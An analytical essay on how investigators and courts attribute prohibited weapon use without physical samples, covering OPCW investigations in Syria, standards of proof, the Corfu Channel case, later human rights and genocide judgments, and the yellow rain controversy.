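# Standards of evidence for attributing prohibited weapon use without physical samples

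## What an accuser has to prove, and how sure it must be

Attribution is a finding that a named party was responsible for an act, which is separate from a finding that the act took place. In arms control, the act is usually the use of a banned weapon, and much of the practice comes from chemical weapons cases. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans these weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements it. Most recent allegations came from the Syrian civil war. A similar problem has recently come up with AI systems, because when one does harm, the company that trained it usually holds the records of what it did.

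The most obvious evidence is physical, such as soil, blood or a piece of the munition, but often nobody outside the area gets any of it in time. Chlorine gas disperses quickly and leaves behind chlorides, which occur nearly everywhere anyway. The nerve agent sarin breaks down in water and damp soil, although its breakdown products last longer. Laboratories can find traces of sarin bound to proteins in a victim's blood for some weeks, but whoever controls the area can keep inspectors out for longer than that.

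Governments decide quickly, using whatever evidence they have at the time. The United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites on 14 April 2018, a week after the attack on the town of Douma (*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2019). The OPCW's investigators named the Syrian air force as the perpetrator in a report announced in January 2023, nearly five years later (OPCW, 2023).

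### Four questions

A sentence like "the army gassed the town" runs together several claims, and the evidence for one can be nearly useless for another:

1. Did anyone use a toxic or otherwise banned weapon at all?
2. Which weapon was it?
3. Who used it?
4. On whose orders?

Witnesses, videos, dead animals and hospital records can help show whether anything toxic was released, but they only narrow down what it was. Pinpoint pupils and convulsions suggest a nerve agent, while coughing and burning eyes fit chlorine and many other things.

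Intent also matters, because under the Convention a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder means it for a permitted purpose and has it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Every party to the Syrian war could get chlorine, which is used as a disinfectant, to purify water and in several industries, according to the *Third report* (2016) of the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), the joint body that named perpetrators in Syria from 2015 to 2017. Finding chlorine at a site therefore doesn't prove that it was a chemical weapon. An accuser also has to show that someone released it to do harm.

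What about a staged attack, in which one side gasses its own area to blame the other? The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which has named perpetrators in Syria since 2019, dealt with this in a footnote to its first report, OPCW (2020). If the people staging the attack release a real chemical weapon, that is still "use" under the treaty. The staging hypothesis therefore competes with other answers to who did it, and an investigator who has shown beyond dispute that sarin was in the air has not yet touched it. (A hoax with no chemical at all is a different hypothesis, and sarin in the air does refute that one.)

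Evidence about the perpetrator tends to come from the means of delivery. For each case the JIM set out to establish the date and time, the weather, the point of impact, the munition, the delivery method, the damage and the medical effects. No single one of these facts identifies the perpetrator, but investigators can combine them to do so. A cylinder that fell from a helicopter points to whoever had helicopters, and a known time and place let an investigator look for a matching flight. This evidence is circumstantial, meaning that the disputed fact is inferred from other facts. It can be very strong or very weak, depending on how many parties could have done the same thing.

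Proving who ordered an attack is harder still, and usually requires documents, intercepted messages or an insider. In its first report the IIT reasoned that air strikes of the kind it was examining happen only on orders from the top of the Syrian armed forces, but it lacked the evidence to establish the specific chain of command. Its mandate would have allowed it to do so, since the IIT read "perpetrator" to cover anyone directly or indirectly involved, including organisers and sponsors, whether individuals, armed groups or governments.

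An accuser may be able to prove that a chemical attack happened but not who carried it out. In March 2019, the Commission of Inquiry on Syria, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2011, published a list of 37 chemical attacks that met its standard of proof. Becker-Jakob (2019) reports in *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria* that the commission held the government responsible for 32 of them and could not identify the perpetrator of the other five.

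### The ladder of standards

A standard of proof sets how sure a body must be before it states a finding. Lawyers commonly speak of four standards, from least to most demanding: reasonable grounds to believe, balance of probabilities, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Only the balance of probabilities translates easily into a number (more than 50 percent).

Most international fact-finding bodies use reasonable grounds, or the similar standard of "reasonable suspicion", according to *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions*, a United Nations guide for people who run such inquiries. The IIT defined the standard as a sufficient and reliable body of information, consistent with other information, that would allow "an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that someone was involved.

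The IIT's wording leaves unclear how demanding its standard is. The team called the standard akin to reasonable suspicion, and one can reasonably suspect a person who is probably innocent. But it also wrote that an objective observer would "reasonably conclude" that a violation took place, which sounds like more than a suspicion. It described its first conclusions as the only ones that could reasonably be reached, which is close to what criminal tribunals require of circumstantial evidence before they convict.

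The IIT described its threshold as consistent with those in domestic and international criminal prosecutions, but the provision it cited from the statute of the International Criminal Court concerns arrest warrants. That court's judges need "substantial grounds to believe" to send a case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. A finding on reasonable grounds is therefore, at least formally, about as strong as the case needed to arrest someone.

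Two UN inquiries used a higher standard, the balance of probabilities. They were the 2011 commission on Libya and the 2010 mission on Israel's interception of a flotilla bound for Gaza. The flotilla mission shows how loosely people use these labels. The UN guide lists it under balance of probabilities, but the mission's own test was whether all its members "felt sure of their conclusions", and English judges tell juries to convict only if they are sure.

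Clear and convincing evidence is a standard between the civil and criminal tests. The commission that settled war claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia used it for serious violations, and the UN inspectors who went to Syria in 2013 used the same phrase for their finding on sarin. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has set a higher standard for the worst charges. Its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia required "fully conclusive" evidence.

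Proof beyond reasonable doubt is the standard in criminal courts, which can imprison people. Aksenova and Bergsmo (2015) attribute the recent growth in fact-finding commissions partly to the limits of those courts, which deal with individuals and specific charges.

The Court requires more proof for graver charges, but the fact-finding bodies make their gravest charges on the lowest standard of proof. The main argument for this, given in the UN guide, is that commissions do not establish guilt. They identify matters that a court or a political body should take up, and it would be odd to require enough proof for a conviction before anyone could investigate properly. Commissions also cannot force anyone to talk. The JIM had no power to compel documents, and it interviewed only people who agreed to it.

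The objection is that readers do not treat these findings as a first step. Governments can impose sanctions or drop bombs without waiting for a court, and in most Syrian cases no court was ever likely to sit. This seems right to me as a criticism of the readers more than of the investigators, who generally state their standard openly.</thinking>The guide also notes that the choice of standard may depend on how much information a commission can get. This is less comfortable. If the bar drops when evidence is scarce, a government that shuts inspectors out faces an easier test for its accusers, and the resulting finding is weaker just where people will dispute it most. (Whether the refusal may itself count as evidence is a separate matter, which the International Court of Justice faced in 1949 over mines in the Corfu Channel.)

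The *First report* (2016) of the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) noted that there was no precedent for naming the users of chemical weapons, and it set its own three grades of evidence: "overwhelming" evidence is highly convincing, "substantial" evidence is very solid, and "sufficient" evidence is credible and reliable enough for the JIM to make a finding. That last definition is nearly circular. The truth commission for El Salvador had used the same three labels in 1993, but it defined "sufficient" as more evidence for the finding than against it, a comparison the JIM's definition leaves out. The lowest grade mattered in practice. The United Nations' *Joint Investigative Mechanism Presents Its Third Report to Security Council* (2016) says the panel had "sufficient information" to hold Syrian forces responsible at Talmenes in 2014 and Sarmin in 2015.

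Governments make national determinations, their own formal findings that someone used a weapon, using the terms of intelligence services, which differ from legal standards of proof. American analysts use two scales. The first expresses probability, and under their standing rules "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. The second rates confidence as low, moderate or high, based on the quality of the sources and reasoning behind the judgment. An analyst can have high confidence that the odds are even, so "high confidence" doesn't correspond to any particular legal standard. No outside body checks whether a government has met its own test.

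### What a sample can and cannot show

A good sample can settle which agent was present. OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), by an expert group that advises the organisation, explains that the way an agent is made leaves particular impurities in it. By comparing those impurities, along with isotopes and trace elements, a laboratory can sometimes work out the likely production route and starting materials, how the product was stored, and whether samples from two attacks are related.

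To trace a sample to its source, the laboratory needs something to compare it with, such as material from a known stockpile. The expert group acknowledged that this is difficult because attacks are rare, reference collections are small, and governments are reluctant to share sensitive data. It described chemical forensics as just one element in a wider investigation.

A match to a stockpile also doesn't prove who used the weapon. It makes the stockpile's owner a much more likely suspect, but somebody could have stolen the material or passed it on, and the impurities don't show who gave the order. Chlorine usually can't even be tied to one side's stockpile, because all sides had it. In the Douma case, the IIT had 70 environmental and biomedical samples, but it still needed witness statements, satellite images and simulations of the cylinders' fall to say who dropped them.

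Physical evidence also needs a chain of custody, a record of who held each item from collection to analysis. The expert group expects that an affected state's own response services will usually reach a scene first, and in a civil war those services work for one of the sides. The JIM received some material with no chain of custody. Even a perfect laboratory result on such material can identify its contents but can't show where it came from.

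Counts of chemical attacks in Syria vary widely, partly because investigators require different amounts of physical evidence. Becker-Jakob compares the Global Public Policy Institute's count of 336 confirmed or highly likely attacks, which the Berlin institute based largely on open sources and testimony, with the 41 counted by the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission. The figures cover different periods, so they are not strictly comparable, but she attributes most of the variation to methods and sources.

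### Who can start an investigation, and who can block it

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) gives a member that suspects a violation several options, the mildest of which is to ask for clarification. Under Article IX (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*), members should first try to clear up doubts among themselves whenever possible. A government that receives a request for clarification has ten days to answer, though its answer may be inadequate.

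The same article preserves the right to a challenge inspection, which one member may demand at short notice on another's territory. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies called this right a key element of the treaty's verification system. The accused government cannot veto the inspection. Only the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it, and three quarters of all its members must vote against it within 12 hours. The accused government can still negotiate over what inspectors see, and it can delay letting them inside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country.

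This power is formidable on paper, but no government used it in the treaty's first 25 years. A common explanation is that finding nothing would embarrass the accuser and seem to clear the accused. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection* argues that the American-led coalition should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing. An inspection might well have tested the claims about the buildings on the target list. It would have been less useful for establishing who attacked Douma, since inspectors can learn little about a helicopter flight from a suspect laboratory.

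The Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate procedure, *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, for attacks that have already happened. Requests go to the Director-General of the OPCW under either Article IX or Article X. According to the International Peace Institute (2017), an Article X investigation examines whether anyone used chemical weapons, while an Article IX investigation can examine whether a particular member state did. Teams can leave in under 24 hours. But only a state that considers itself attacked can invoke Article X. In a civil war that state may be the suspect, and victims in an opposition-held town cannot make the request themselves.

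The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which dates from the 1980s, covers countries outside the treaty. Any UN member may bring the Secretary-General an allegation, and he decides whether to send experts. He doesn't need a Security Council vote, but the experts still need the host government to let them in. In early 2013 Syria itself asked for an investigation, followed by France and Britain, and the team reached Damascus in mid-August.

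After Syria joined the CWC, diplomats built three more bodies, each to get round a limit of the existing ones.

| Body | Who set it up | Could it name a perpetrator? | How it graded its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General's team, 2013 | Secretary-General, at the request of states | No | Case by case, in its own words |
| Fact-Finding Mission (FFM), from 2014 | OPCW Director-General | No | Use, or likely use |
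| JIM, 2015–2017 | UN Security Council | Yes | Sufficient, substantial, overwhelming |
| IIT, at work since 2019 | Conference of all CWC members | Yes | Reasonable grounds |

Both the JIM and the IIT could take up only attacks that the FFM had already found to be certain or likely, a limit that the last column doesn't show. A case that failed at the FFM therefore never reached the investigators who could name those responsible.

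The JIM closed in 2017 after Russia vetoed the Security Council's renewal of its mandate. The following June, the CWC's members created the IIT by a vote of 82 to 24 in their own conference, where a two-thirds majority is enough and no state has a veto. The IIT still could not enter Syria without the government's consent. According to the UN guide, commissions facing such refusals have still reached conclusions by interviewing people in neighbouring countries and relying more on public material.

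### Three witnesses, or one witness three times

Without samples, an accusation rests mostly on corroboration, which is support for a claim from a source independent of the first. The UN guide advises investigators to look for two other independent and reliable sources for each piece of information, though it accepts one if the original source is good. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why independence matters.

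Suppose that before anyone speaks, an investigator puts the chance of a chemical attack on a village at 10 percent. That is odds of 1 to 9. A witness then describes the attack. Suppose such an account is three times likelier if the attack happened than if it did not (say 60 percent against 20 percent, allowing for error, rumour and lies). The investigator multiplies the odds by three:

- After one account the odds are 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent.
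- After two independent accounts they are 9 to 9, or 50 percent.
- After three they are 27 to 9, or 75 percent.

Suppose instead that all three people are repeating what one neighbour told them. The second and third accounts would exist whether or not the neighbour was right, so they add nothing, and the probability stays at 25 percent. The interview notes could look the same whether the accounts were independent or repeated. A 75 percent probability comfortably meets the balance of probabilities standard, while 25 percent justifies further investigation. Both figures fall well short of what a criminal court would require. With witnesses of this quality, five independent accounts would be needed to pass 95 percent.

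The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. An investigator who began at 50 percent, perhaps because the same army had used gas nearby the month before, would reach 96 percent on the same three independent accounts. Two governments can assess the same evidence honestly and disagree only because they started from different probabilities.

The arithmetic also applies to each question separately. Accounts from three people who smelled chlorine and fell ill raise the odds that someone released it. But if they saw and heard nothing of how it arrived, and both sides had chlorine, their accounts are about equally likely whoever released it, so they barely change the odds of either side being responsible.

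Dependence between sources is usually partial and hard to see. Refugees talk to one another, newspapers quote the same doctor, and allied intelligence services may be relying on a single intercept. Official bodies also share evidence. The JIM accepted the FFM's evidence "as is", without reviewing its methods or the truth of its sources. Where both bodies find that someone used chlorine, the JIM therefore counts as a second source only to the extent that its own interviews and analysis support the finding.

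## The Corfu Channel mines, 1946–1949: proof when the accused state controls the site

On 22 October 1946 four British warships sailed north from Corfu through the strait between that Greek island and Albania. Off the Bay of Saranda, in Albanian waters, the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine. Another destroyer, *Volage*, took *Saumarez* in tow and struck a second mine. The explosions killed 44 sailors and injured 42. Britain blamed Albania, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) gave judgment in April 1949.

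The physical evidence was good, but it didn't show who had laid the mines. Three weeks after the explosions, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines loose in the same stretch of water, and experts in Malta examined two of them. They were German GY contact mines. The most likely witnesses to the minelaying were the crew that did it and the Albanian look-outs on the coast.

### From who laid the mines to who knew

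In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice first considered whether this minefield had caused the explosions. Albania suggested that the ships had hit stray mines and that somebody had laid the field afterwards. The Court's naval experts ruled out floating mines based on the damage to the hulls. If the field was laid later, the ships must have struck two other moored mines of about the same power, close together in the place where the field was later found. Those mines would have had to survive a sweep in 1944 and two checks in early 1945. The Court found this too improbable to accept.

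Britain then claimed that Albania had laid the mines, had connived with whoever did, or had at least known about them. It barely argued that Albania had laid them, since the country had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats.

For the second claim, Britain argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's agreement. Its main witness, former Yugoslav naval officer Karel Kovacic, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two minesweepers at the port of Sibenik. He said the ships left around 18 October and came back a few days after the explosions. Britain added that Yugoslavia was the only country in the area with GY mines and had signed a treaty of friendship and mutual assistance with Albania that July.

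The Court sent two experts to Sibenik to check Kovacic's account, but still found the allegation against Yugoslavia unproved. Kovacic had seen ships being loaded but had not seen them lay anything, and he had heard the rest from other people. Britain had not shown that Yugoslavia owned any GY mines, and the treaty between Yugoslavia and Albania was not evidence that they had committed a crime together. The judges wrote that "a charge of such exceptional gravity" required more certainty. They spent even less time on a suggestion by Albania's counsel that Greece might have laid the mines, for which he admitted he had no proof. No court has ever identified the minelayers.

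That left the claim that Albania must have known. Here the Court set out a rule in several steps, which later courts and lawyers have quoted ever since:

- A state can be asked to explain an unlawful act on its territory, and it cannot get out of this by replying that it knows nothing.
- Control of the territory does not prove that the state knew of the act or who committed it, and does not shift the burden of proof onto that state.
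- Control does, however, often keep the victim from getting direct proof. The victim should therefore have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".
- The inferences must still leave no room for reasonable doubt.

The rule lets a victim rely on more kinds of evidence but, at least formally, does not lower the certainty required, which is close to that required in a criminal court.

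Albania's behaviour was the first of two groups of facts that persuaded the Court. Its coastal guns had fired towards two British cruisers in May 1946, and an Albanian officer testified that look-outs had orders to report every movement in the channel. After the sweep in November, Albania protested to the United Nations about the British ships but not about the minefield, although laying one there without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. Greece immediately appointed a commission to investigate the explosions, while Albania never opened an inquiry.

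The second was geography. The experts estimated that the minelayers took two to two and a half hours and passed within about 500 metres of the shore. To test what a look-out would have noticed, they went to Saranda in January 1949 and ran a blacked-out motor ship past the look-out post at St. George's Monastery on a moonless night. Observers heard its engine at 1,800 metres and could see it out to about 1,900 metres. The experts called it indisputable that coastguards keeping a normal watch in normal weather must have noticed the operation.

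The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, because it had known about the mines and failed to warn anyone. The judges did not need to know exactly when Albania learned of them. Even if the mines had been laid only the night before, Albania had time to send a warning, since the look-outs reported the British ships at about one o'clock and *Saumarez* hit a mine almost two hours later.

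Judge Milovan Zoričić disagreed with this part of the judgment and thought there was room for reasonable doubt. He pointed out that nobody knew the date of the minelaying or the weather that night. Britain had not proved that Albania had a look-out at Denta Point, the only post from which, on his reading of the experts, look-outs would necessarily have seen the minelaying. The monastery was 2,000 metres from the nearest mine, slightly beyond the range at which the observers had heard or seen the test ship. Look-outs there might have noticed vessels passing without guessing that they were about to lay mines. He also thought it hard to infer much from the conduct of a new government with no diplomatic experience.

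These are good objections, and the Court accepted the one about Denta Point. Albania's silence in November is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a government that found out late and then protected an ally could also have stayed silent. The stronger evidence is that the minelaying was slow and close to a shore where look-outs had orders to report everything. This makes Albania's knowledge very probable, but excluding reasonable doubt requires assuming that the look-outs were awake and the night was clear.

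Albania was best placed to supply evidence on both points, for instance from its coastguards' records. *Corfu Channel Case*, an editorial comment in a law journal, argued that the Court's approach had "the practical effect of shifting the burden of proof", even though the judges had said the burden did not shift. It added that the same inferences would not have been enough to prove Albania or Yugoslavia guilty of complicity. Both observations seem correct. Britain won its judgment by falling back on a charge that circumstantial evidence could support.

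In December 1949 the Court set the compensation at £843,947. Albania refused to pay, and the two governments settled only in 1992, for two million dollars.

### The British side of the record

Britain had obtained the mines by sweeping the channel on 12 and 13 November 1946 despite Albania's refusal, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers standing off to the west. One of its justifications was that the evidence might disappear if it waited. The Court unanimously rejected this. The judges wrote that a right to seize evidence on another state's territory would in practice belong to the most powerful states and could easily pervert international justice. They treated Albania's failure to investigate as an extenuating circumstance and ordered no remedy beyond a declaration that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty.

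The Court did not exclude the mines recovered in the illegal sweep, and its finding that the explosions came from a newly laid minefield depends on them. A state that reads the judgment cynically could conclude that if it seizes the evidence, it will win the case and receive only a reprimand.

Britain also withheld evidence. Albania argued that the October voyage was a show of force and a spying mission rather than the "innocent passage" that international law allows through a strait. A report by the commander of *Volage* mentioned naval orders, referenced as XCU, in a passage about studying Albanian defences at close range. The Court asked Britain for the orders, but Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses declined to answer questions about them.

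An adverse inference is a conclusion drawn against a party because it withholds evidence. The Court declined to draw one here. It said the refusal to produce the evidence did not justify any conclusion different from what the events showed. The ships had sailed in line with their guns in the normal position, and they had not opened fire even after two hit mines. The judges held by fourteen votes to two that the October voyage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

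The Court held Albania's silence against it but did not hold Britain's refusal to produce its naval orders against Britain. A reasonable defence is that many people had watched what the British ships did, so the orders could add only what their commanders intended, whereas Albania had kept quiet about the matter in dispute. But the purpose of the voyage was also in dispute, and the judges accepted the British account of the orders without reading them. The Court's Statute offers little guidance, providing only that the Court shall take "formal note" of a refusal to produce documents.

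### What later courts did with the rule

The case gave later judges two ideas that are in tension: a victim who cannot reach the evidence may rely on inference, and a very grave charge needs very strong proof.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights developed the first idea in *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988). Armed men had seized Manfredo Velásquez, a student, in Tegucigalpa in 1981, and nobody saw him again. There was no body, and the state denied holding him. The court first asked whether Honduran officials had carried out or tolerated a practice of making people disappear, and found that between 100 and 150 people had vanished in this way from 1981 to 1984. It then found that Velásquez's disappearance fitted the practice.

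The judges in that case gave circumstantial evidence special importance because a disappearance is an attempt to destroy direct evidence. They also held that a state, unlike a criminal defendant, cannot defend itself by citing a lack of evidence that only it could provide. Its silence or evasive answers could count as an admission, unless the record indicated otherwise. This goes further than *Corfu Channel*, but the standard of proof was also lower. The allegations had to be established "in a convincing manner", not beyond reasonable doubt.

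The ICJ took up the second idea in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), where it derived its "fully conclusive" standard from the passage on collusion in *Corfu Channel*. Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide and wanted the minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, the body at the top of the Yugoslav military. Serbia had produced them with passages blacked out, and the Court declined Bosnia's request to order full copies. Bosnia then asked the judges to at least draw conclusions from the redactions. The Court replied that Bosnia had extensive other evidence, especially the records of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion.

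The Court drew no visible inference. It found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica and that Serbia had failed to prevent it, but not that Serbia had committed it or directed those who did. The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented. He thought the minutes could reasonably be expected to shed light on whether Serbia had done either, and that the Court should have shifted the burden of proof or allowed more inference, as its own past practice suggested. The majority had a point about the other evidence, because the *Corfu Channel* rule is meant for victims who cannot get proof, but thousands of pages about what happened at Srebrenica do not replace the minutes of the people said to be behind it.

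In *Carter v. Russia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights drew the inference openly. Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer, died in London in 2006 after drinking tea laced with polonium-210, a radioactive poison. British investigators traced the polonium across the city to two Russians, Andrei Lugovoi and Dmitri Kovtun. The physical evidence was about as good as such evidence gets, but it showed only who had carried the poison. Litvinenko's widow asked the court to hold the Russian state responsible.

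The judges found beyond reasonable doubt that the two men had killed him. They also found a strong prima facie case, one that stands unless rebutted, that the men had acted for the state. If it had been a rogue operation, Russia had the information to show this. Russia refused to hand over its investigation file and made no serious attempt to offer another explanation. The court drew inferences from the refusal and, by six votes to one, held Russia responsible for the killing. It also found that withholding the file breached Russia's duty to co-operate with the court.

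The ICJ returned to inference in November 2026, when it held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2017. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the court had never before found a state responsible for committing genocide. The UN's fact-finding mission had worked without access to Myanmar and relied heavily on interviews with refugees. Courthouse News reported from the hearings that Myanmar's lawyers argued the judges could not simply assume that reports by campaigning groups proved the facts those reports were cited for.

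According to the law firm Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), the Court still required "fully conclusive" evidence. When the judges infer an intent to destroy a group from a pattern of conduct, that intent must also be the only reasonable inference. Myanmar said it had been fighting insurgents, but the judges found that this did not explain the whole pattern. They also rejected the suggestion that Myanmar only wanted to drive the Rohingya out.

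The judges clarified how rival explanations count. A state can want to defeat an insurgency and to destroy a group at the same time, so proof of the first aim does not refute the second. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, writes that the judges agreed on this but split over which inferences the evidence allowed. He wants courts to test first whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation, and then whether that explanation rules out the charge. The Court had done something similar with the stray mines in 1949. Cohen and Shany (2026), however, argue in *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

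Refusal to co-operate seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) has a separate passage on Myanmar's non-co-operation, in the part on questions of proof. But the Court inferred intent only from things Myanmar had done, such as singling out Rohingya villages and attacking children, and not from any refusal to co-operate.

The case also shows another way to deal with a state that controls the site. The International Court of Justice (2020) recorded that The Gambia asked in December 2019 for an order that Myanmar grant access. The interim measures that the Court ordered in January 2020, listed in Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), required Myanmar to preserve evidence but not to grant access. In 2026 the Court found that Myanmar had breached that duty. The finding doesn't restore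 the evidence, but it means that a state can be held responsible for losing evidence without anyone having to guess what it would have shown.

### What a refusal is worth

A refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of guilt the more often innocent states also refuse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 200 accused states are guilty, that 90 of the guilty states refuse access because inspectors would find something, and that 60 of the innocent ones refuse because they have military secrets or resent the accusation. Guilty states then account for 90 of the 150 refusals, so a refusal raises the probability of guilt only from 50 to 60 percent.

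Now suppose states can use a safe, confidential channel, in which an expert whom both sides trust reads the file in private and reports only on the disputed point. Most innocent states no longer have much reason to refuse, and only 10 do. Guilty states have the same reason to refuse as before. Of the 100 refusals, 90 come from guilty states, so a state that refuses has a 90 percent probability of being guilty.

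| Situation | Guilty states that refuse | Innocent states that refuse | Probability of guilt after a refusal | Probability of guilt after consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe channel | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Safe channel | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Safe channel, but the guilty can doctor their files | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |

The last row shows a weakness of the confidential channel. A guilty state will often consent if it can remove the damaging pages first, so its consent does little to clear it. A confidential channel therefore needs some check that the file is complete, or an early order to preserve the file.

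The weight of a refusal also depends on the starting probability of guilt. If only 10 percent of accused states are guilty, a refusal raises that probability to about 14 percent without the channel and to 50 percent with it. If a refusal were enough by itself, anyone could make up a charge, demand to see a military base and treat the refusal as proof. The human rights courts guarded against this by asking for independent evidence first. That evidence was the practice of disappearances in Honduras and the polonium trail in London.

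The main objection to adverse inferences is that states often have lawful reasons for secrecy. Britain said the orders it withheld concerned what to do if the coast opened fire, and any navy would want to keep such orders from a country that might fire on its ships. An innocent state may also have something else to hide, such as an unrelated weapons programme or a debt to an ally. (An AI company asked for its logs can have similar reasons, including its customers' privacy.) If courts punish every refusal, they pressure innocent states to reveal secrets they are entitled to keep.

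A court can remove much of a state's lawful reason for withholding evidence before it counts the refusal against that state. In 1949 the judges could have offered to read the XCU orders in private, or to let their own naval experts do it. In the Bosnian case a similar safeguard already existed, because the war crimes tribunal had obtained the minutes and protected parts of them with a confidentiality order. A state that turns down a fair offer of this kind has to explain its remaining objection.

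This answers most, but not all, of the objection. A government may sincerely distrust the arrangement, especially if it thinks the experts will leak or if some of the judges come from hostile countries, and then innocent states will refuse far more than 10 percent of the time. Nobody has good data on how often innocent states refuse. A court can usually treat a refusal as evidence of guilt, and as stronger evidence after a safe offer, but it has no basis for a precise figure.

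A state's refusal to produce evidence also supports inferences only about what that evidence could have shown. The British orders might have shown what the squadron was sent to do, but they could not have identified who laid the mines.

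## Yellow rain, 1975–1987: refugee testimony and a disputed charge

Britain had the mines as evidence in the Corfu Channel case, but the American officials who accused the Soviet Union and its allies of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia never recovered a munition. No Western observer saw an attack there. The officials relied on refugees' accounts, some powders and spotted leaves, and laboratory results that other laboratories could not repeat.

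Most of the refugees were Hmong, a people from the highlands of Laos. The CIA had recruited a Hmong army to fight the Lao communists and the North Vietnamese. After the communists won in 1975, they attacked the Hmong who kept resisting, and tens of thousands fled across the Mekong into Thailand. Some said aircraft had dropped coloured smoke, powder or liquid on their villages, and that people and animals then sickened and died. Most often they described yellow drops that sounded like rain on the roofs.

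Similar reports came from Cambodia after Vietnam invaded in December 1978, mainly from soldiers of the ousted Khmer Rouge regime, and from Afghanistan after the Soviet invasion a year later. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) puts the claims up to December 1981 at 260 incidents with at least 6,500 deaths in Laos, and 124 attacks with 981 deaths in Cambodia.

### From the camps to a speech in Berlin

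The US embassy in Bangkok first reported lethal gas attacks to Washington in September 1978, relying on three refugees and warning that the information was raw. In June 1979 American diplomats interviewed 22 Hmong, 19 of whom described a yellowish agent. Two of them handed over leaves with yellow spots a few millimetres across. An Army medical team completed 38 more interviews that October. The State Department protested to Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union, and in August 1980 it published a collection of press accounts and declassified intelligence reports.

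Army chemists found no known chemical weapon in the samples. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, an Army toxicologist, suggested trichothecenes as the cause. These poisons, made by moulds that grow on grain, can cause vomiting, blistering and bleeding, symptoms similar to those some refugees had described. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota then tested a leaf and stem from Cambodia and reported three trichothecenes.

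*Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) draws on declassified documents to show that the origin of this sample was unclear. A Thai army officer had given the vegetation to an American official in March. It reportedly came from an area where Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill after drinking the water and passing through a place with a strange, perfume-like smell. They had seen no spraying aircraft or chemical shells. An embassy doctor who examined patients blamed chronic malaria or other natural diseases, and possibly battle fatigue. The Army had also noted mould growing on the vegetation, which complicated the evidence because the suspected poison comes from mould.

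On 31 August the office of Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, asked Watson's agency to prepare the result for release. She and her colleagues thought this "ill-advised", because no other test had confirmed it. Burt advised Secretary of State Alexander Haig to keep the result from the press for the moment to give it the greatest impact. On the basis of this one positive result from one laboratory, Haig announced in West Berlin on 13 September that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare.

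American intelligence agencies set out the fuller case in a secret estimate in February 1982. They conceded that their evidence of the Soviet role was not scientific proof, but called the case "thoroughly convincing". Laos and Vietnam refused access to a United Nations expert group, which concluded that December that it could not call the allegations proven, but could not dismiss the circumstantial evidence that someone might have used a toxic substance in some instances.

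### The laboratories disagree

More positive results followed Haig's speech. Researchers at the University of Minnesota reported trichothecenes in four more environmental samples and in blood, urine or tissue from about 20 people. Joseph Rosen, a chemist at Rutgers University, found the toxins in a yellow powder that ABC News had brought back from a refugee camp.

Government laboratories in four countries then looked for the same toxins. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) collects the totals. Meselson and Robinson were prominent critics of the charge, but the US Army reported its own figure to the Senate, and the British government told Parliament that its scientists had found nothing.

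| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Trichothecenes reported |
|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota | About 80 blood and urine samples by 1983, plus vegetation, powders and autopsy tissue | Nearly 40% of the blood and urine samples, 5 environmental samples, autopsy tissue |
| Rutgers University | Yellow powder, autopsy tissue | Both |
| US Army, Aberdeen, Maryland | 251 environmental samples | None |
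| Porton Down, Britain | About 50 environmental, about 20 blood and urine | None |
| Swedish defence research institute | About 50 | None |
| French defence laboratory | No total given | None |

The most direct comparison involved a powder labelled C-168-81, which an aircraft had supposedly sprayed near Phu Bia, a mountain stronghold of the Hmong, on 13 March 1981. Minnesota reported 143 parts per million of the trichothecene T-2, its highest result for any sample from an alleged attack. The Army and Porton Down tested their own portions of the powder and found no T-2, though both should have been able to detect a few parts per million.

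The blood and urine results also conflict. If 40 percent of such samples really contained the toxins, and Porton's 20 samples were comparable and independent, the chance that all 20 would be negative is about 1 in 27,000 (0.6 to the 20th power).

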